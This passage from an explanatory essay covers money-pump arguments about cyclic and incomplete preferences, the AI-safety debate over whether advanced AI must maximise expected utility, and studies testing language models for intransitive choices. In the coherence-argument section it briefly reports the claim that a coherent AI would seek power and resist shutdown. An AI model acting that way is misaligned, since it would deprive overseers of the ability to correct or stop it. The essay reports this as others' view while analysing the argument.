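The customer now makes only one payment, so the complaint that nobody would make three trades in a row no longer applies. But her predictions still use Anand's conditionals, such as "if she held A and someone offered her C, she would accept." At step 3 she holds A and someone offers her C, but she has also passed up A⁻ and B. To predict that she would still take C, she needs a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, under which an option's rationality at a given point doesn't depend on parts of the series she can no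 longer reach.

The investor with three portfolios is a good test because she cares about what she turns down. At step 3, if she compares only the two portfolios that remain, she takes C because it is more likely to pay more. Working back, she would take B at step 2. She therefore pays the penny at step 1, since A will probably pay more than B even after losing a penny. Being able to choose from all three portfolios doesn't help her, because she never gets to make that choice.

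But suppose that her clients remember every portfolio she passed up. B then still counts at step 3, and she keeps A because it is the most likely of the three to come first. She can foresee this at step 2, so she has no reason to settle for B, which is the least likely to come first. She turns down the first offer as well and ends up with A without paying. The stopping rule therefore defeats this pump, but only if she keeps counting options that are no longer available.

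Anand and Schick both suggested, roughly, that someone can prefer A⁻ to B and still prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". A familiar worry is that allowing unlimited distinctions between outcomes would leave the axioms empty. Gustafsson adds that the chance to keep A is a sunk cost. At step 1 the agent already knows that she won't keep A if she goes on, so she should treat A as lost and compare A⁻ with B.

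History can matter, though. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although she could still give it to Benjamin. Gustafsson answers that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. If so, the mother's preferences respect separability, because fairness is part of the outcome she is choosing.

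The investor could give the same answer, since her clients' memory of B is as real as a child's grievance. On Gustafsson's view, she would then be choosing between more finely described outcomes, and her preferences among those needn't be cyclic. The trader gets nothing from her whether or not we call her preferences cyclic. An investor who simply hates certain pairings could also refuse C at step 3 because he passed up B earlier, but he has no reason to let B matter. Anand's objection, read as a denial of separability, therefore holds only for people whose reasons for their cyclic preferences are also reasons to care about what they turned down earlier.

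### Sticking to a plan

The customer could also decide at step 1 to finish with A, and then turn down everything else because that was her plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and thought it a better policy than backward induction. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how she might stick to the plan and argues that none of them is a successful defence of cyclic preferences.

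On one account, she keeps A at step 3 although she prefers C, all things considered. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, because she made the plan to avoid paying for A, and at step 3 she no longer risks that and can have C instead. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she avoids the pump by giving up her cyclic preferences. The plan might instead make her unable to take C, but binding herself in this way, as Odysseus did at the mast, would be an extra option at step 1 that the original problem doesn't include. Nor does it help if she sticks to the plan only while she doesn't prefer something else, because at step 3 she prefers C.

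On the remaining two accounts, she prefers to keep to her plans, either as a second-order preference about how to act or as part of what she wants from the outcome. Gustafsson argues that the first account reduces to the second, since her overall preferences should already include everything she cares about. He then asks why she should care at step 3 about a decision she made at step 1, when her reasons for making it no longer apply. He is arguing that this kind of concern is unreasonable, not that it is inconsistent, and he acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of rational choice. A Humean who lets people want whatever they like could accept every step of the pump and still allow someone to value keeping to her own plans.

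The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a more limited policy in 2017, called self-regulation. The customer avoids, where she can, any option that could lead, through choices she is permitted to make, to a result she would never have picked from the full menu. She would never pick A⁻ with A on the list, so she refuses the first offer and keeps her penny. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows that her refusal is irrational, and that whether she avoids exploitation is irrelevant. But on that view, her only mistake is passing up A⁻ when she could expect to end with B. Nobody has taken money from her, so the argument no longer has the feature that made money pumps persuasive.

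Rabinowicz thinks a resolute person faces each decision afresh and could depart from her plan, so she hasn't simply committed herself in advance. He regards resoluteness as a useful form of self-control that people have to different degrees. But he doesn't think rationality requires it, so a person who lacks it may lose money to the trader without being irrational.

He supports this with a case in which the victim's beliefs are reasonable. A woman thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash her overnight into giving a certain theory only even odds. If that happens, she thinks now, the theory will still be 75% likely to be true. A bookmaker offers her these bets, each of which looks fair to her when he offers it:

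- Today she pays 1 for a ticket worth 5 if the brainwashing happens.
- Today she also pays 15 for a ticket worth 20 if the theory is true, with a full refund if there is no brainwashing.
- Tomorrow, if the brainwashing has happened, he buys the second ticket back for 10.

Without the brainwashing she loses 1 on the first ticket. With it she gains 4 on the first and loses 5 on the second, so she is down by 1 either way. Refusing today's bets doesn't help her if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer regardless and adds a small bonus to each bet. She knows that she will accept tomorrow, when she is no longer thinking clearly, and taking today's bets leaves her better off than refusing them would. Her beliefs are well founded even though they expose her to a certain loss. Rabinowicz concludes that a person's cyclic preferences might also be well founded even though a trader can profit from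 them.

Rabinowicz recognises that the comparison isn't perfect, because the woman expects her judgement to get worse, while the customer expects to have the same preferences at every step. He also compares the customer to a married couple who share their property. The wife ranks three goods y, x, z from best to worst, but her husband likes z better than y. A trader can get the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, collecting a fee each time, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences. But the couple lose money because they disagree. The customer has the same preferences about every pair of options at steps 1 and 3 and still can't get A for free, and Gustafsson blames those preferences.

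## Whether advanced AI must maximise expected utility, 2008 to 2026

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about which preferences are rational, and some writers on AI safety use them to predict how advanced AI will behave. In his 2008 talk on "the basic AI drives", which Self-Aware Systems posted in 2009, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals. A chess program that also wants to play checkers, for example, has to weigh one game against the other, and it can encode the answer in a utility function. Omohundro also thought that a system without such a function has weaknesses that make it waste resources, just as someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

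The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, a diner prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves him a penny poorer with the slice he started with. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better. He thinks a large family of "coherence theorems" generalises the example, so any agent that avoids such losses must look as if it has consistent probabilities and utilities.

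The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the argument in roughly these steps before rejecting it:

1. An agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI won't choose dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser.

People who accept the conclusion often add that such a system would try to gain power and would resist being shut down.

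### Whether the agent has to lose

Yudkowsky and Thornley don't mention Anand, but his objection to the money pump is relevant to step 1. Each of the diner's three preferences concerns a single swap, and he loses his penny only if he makes all three swaps in a row. If he knows which offers are coming and that a refusal ends the series, he can pay for the pineapple and stop there.

In the comments under Thornley's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah offered a small theorem that seems to close this gap. He describes an agent by a function that gives the amount it would pay to switch from any current state of the world to any proposed one. Suppose the agent cannot be money-pumped, meaning that no round trip ever costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand money to go from 3 back to 1. But Shah's function assigns each switch the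 same price whatever the agent's history, which is the assumption that Anand refused to grant. Shah acknowledged that his definition leaves out any dependence on time.

Gustafsson's money pumps exploit even an agent with foresight, provided that its later choices don't depend on options it has passed up. He defends this condition, separability, as a requirement of rationality. Thornley points out that the argument about AI instead needs a claim about what advanced systems will actually do. This helps Anand's side. Suppose an AI with cyclic preferences avoids losing money by sticking to a plan, or by letting the options it passed up affect its later choices. A philosopher may still call its choices irrational, but a training process that penalises losses would not penalise them.

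Anand's defence doesn't make it likely that capable AI will have cyclic preferences. Developers often train systems to get results, and going in circles wastes time and computation even if no trader exploits it. This is a good reason, independent of the money pump, to expect few cycles on tasks like those in training. It is a weaker reason to expect few cycles on other tasks, because a cycle that never comes up in training doesn't hurt performance there.

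Step 2 has a similar problem. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, objects that the danger of exploitation doesn't show that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser, and that real agents can only approximate one. Yudkowsky agrees that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He adds that if a powerful AI goes in circles too subtly for humans to notice, it will still look coherent to us. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that the benefits of complying with the axioms have to be weighed against the drawbacks. An AI that rarely meets a clever trader may do better to accept an occasional loss than to check all its preferences against one another.

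### The other axioms

Even a perfect money pump for cycles would leave most of expected utility theory undefended. Thornley reviewed the results that people call coherence theorems and found that none states step 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from the axioms and doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments concern losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thought was the real argument, connects undominated policies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Shah agreed that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense, though he thought it unreasonable to expect authors to list every assumption when they describe a theorem in English.

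Yudkowsky's argument for independence adapts Allais's example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. In his version, someone with these preferences has a switch set to A and knows that a coin will be tossed. On heads she gets nothing. On tails she gets the certain million if the switch is at A, and the 90% gamble if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million, so she pays another penny to move it back.

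She needn't lose her pennies either. If she knows she will be able to move the switch back, she can see that the first penny would buy her nothing, and leave the switch at A. She then gets the 50% chance of $1 million, although she would have preferred the 45% chance of $5 million. Gustafsson has also designed pumps for independence and continuity, but like his pumps for transitivity, they assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

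Completeness is therefore the axiom on which the others depend, and it is the one that Thornley attacks. He imagines someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle the matter, so she isn't indifferent. Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. She prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them. A trader can try this:

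| Choice | She can keep | Or swap it for |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second, if she swapped | B | A⁻ |

Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both and end up with A⁻ when she could have kept A. But she doesn't have to make them. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. If she follows this policy, she won't take A⁻ after turning down A, so she keeps the album.

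He also argues that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee her later options. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if it ruled out B, because she likes A better, and left her with C, which she likes less than B. But then she likes both B and C less than A, so with foresight she would not have turned A down.

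The proof fails for cyclic preferences, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's three-step pump shows. The customer can take A⁻ at once, go on and take B, or go on again and choose between C and A. Under Thornley's policy she turns down A⁻, which rules out B because she prefers A⁻ to B. Turning down B rules out C, so she pays nothing but has to take A at the last step although she prefers C. Someone with incomplete preferences gives up much less, because she only has to choose a particular way when she prefers neither option.

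Gustafsson takes the opposite view of the egg and the album. Under separability, what the chooser turned down earlier is irrelevant at the second choice. She has no preference between B and A⁻, so she may take A⁻, which means her preferences permit her to throw away a dollar. The dispute over completeness therefore depends on the same premise as the dispute over cycles. Gustafsson's premise is again about what is rational, and an AI that follows Thornley's policy keeps its dollar whether or not the premise is true. In 2023 Sami Petersen, another critic of the coherence argument, developed a formal choice rule that also protects agents with incomplete preferences.

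In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say their critique parallels those of Thornley, Petersen and Bales. They conclude that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility, and that maximising it doesn't guarantee rationality, since expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They suggest that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited domain but don't fit any single utility function.

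### What the conclusion rules out

Even if all three steps are sound, it is unclear what we would learn about an AI from being told that it maximises expected utility. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah argues that we may learn nothing. For any sequence of behaviour, such as a robot twitching for ever, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which the robot does exactly that and 0 to every other history. The robot maximises this function perfectly, although it isn't pursuing anything we would ordinarily call a goal.

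The same redescription of outcomes also defends the diner. If he values going round the menu, then "mushroom after two changes of mind" is a different outcome from simply getting mushroom, and he paid a penny for something he wanted. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the more familiar case of a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home, which nobody considers a money pump.

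Shah's result is close to Anand's translation theorem, although Shah reached it differently. Both remove an apparent violation by describing the options in more detail, but Shah's covers all of expected utility theory rather than only transitivity, as Anand's does.

The coherence argument therefore faces the problem that Broome faced with Maurice. If an AI's utilities may depend on its entire history, even the twitching robot maximises expected utility, so the conclusion predicts nothing. Restricting utilities to final results makes the conclusion predict a good deal, but someone then has to show that the AI cares only about those results. Shah thinks that there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will have goals, but that coherence arguments aren't among them. One could appeal to training, for instance, since developers who reward a system only for its results give it little reason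 to value how it achieves them. AI Impacts also accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour, and notes that the arguments don't apply to a system without the relevant kind of preferences.

### Testing language models for cycles

Researchers have begun to measure how often existing AI systems make cyclic choices. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from earlier experiments with people, including Tversky's. In a typical question, a model chose between a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They used five sets of five gambles, presented each pair in both orders and six formats, and ran every question with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total.

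Because the models don't always give the same answer, the researchers used two definitions of transitivity for probabilities. Under the first, if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time. Under the second, the model acts as if it drew a transitive ranking at random for each choice. Of 600 statistical comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

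Song and colleagues cite Anand's 1993 paper as a source for the money pump without mentioning that he rejected it. Their test is also easier to pass than it looks, because they combined the answers from both orders of presentation. A model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time, which satisfies both definitions.

A follow-up from the same group shows how much averaging can hide. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, at six levels of severity. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model and analysed each level and order of presentation separately, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. Their results were:

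| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| The likelier choices fit a single ranking | 36 of 60 |
| Every choice follows that ranking with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| The choices fit a random mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models showed a transitive ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

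Other studies have found more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the probability of a cycle falls sharply as models get larger, to below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% if the preference within each pair were decided by a coin toss. The models were stating preferences about outcomes such as receiving a kayak. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and also found fewer cycles in more capable models.

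In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores for choices between portfolios ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. The same models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding or removing other options shouldn't change which of two options an agent favours. Butler and Blavatskyy's investor also violates it when she switches from A to C after B is withdrawn. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single utility ranking for each model and topic predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices across seven models, but that these preferences don't reliably motivate the models in other tasks.

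Where cycles do occur, they may not be random mistakes. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking with random noise could explain the overall pattern of choices, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. A mixture of several transitive rankings often predicted the choices better. Such a mixture can produce cycles, just as voters who each have transitive preferences can produce a majority cycle. Wasson and colleagues found that few of their sets fit a mixture, but they required an exact fit, whereas Chawla and colleagues allowed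 for some random answers and compared predictions.

Reasoning before answering also seems to help. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models complied more with all four axioms when they could think first. Song's and Wasson's teams tested models without this ability, so their results may overstate how disordered the preferences of reasoning models are. For independence and continuity, however, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their money, so those tests show whether a model can follow expected utility theory when asked, not whether its own preferences fit the theory.

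Cycles decline with capability, as an advocate of the coherence argument would predict. This is weak evidence for the argument, because larger models might become more consistent simply by understanding the questions better, without any pressure from exploitation. The tests in these studies also do not offer a model a series of trades. Song and colleagues deliberately kept each choice separate, so they measured Anand's conditionals about single exchanges. A model that made cyclic choices in such a test might still refuse the third trade if it could remember the first two.

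The tests are even less informative about completeness. A model that has to answer "1" or "2" will pick one whether or not it has a preference, so an experimenter can't tell a gap in its preferences from a preference or a tie. To find a gap, the experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choices shift, as Thornley does with the egg and the extra dollar.
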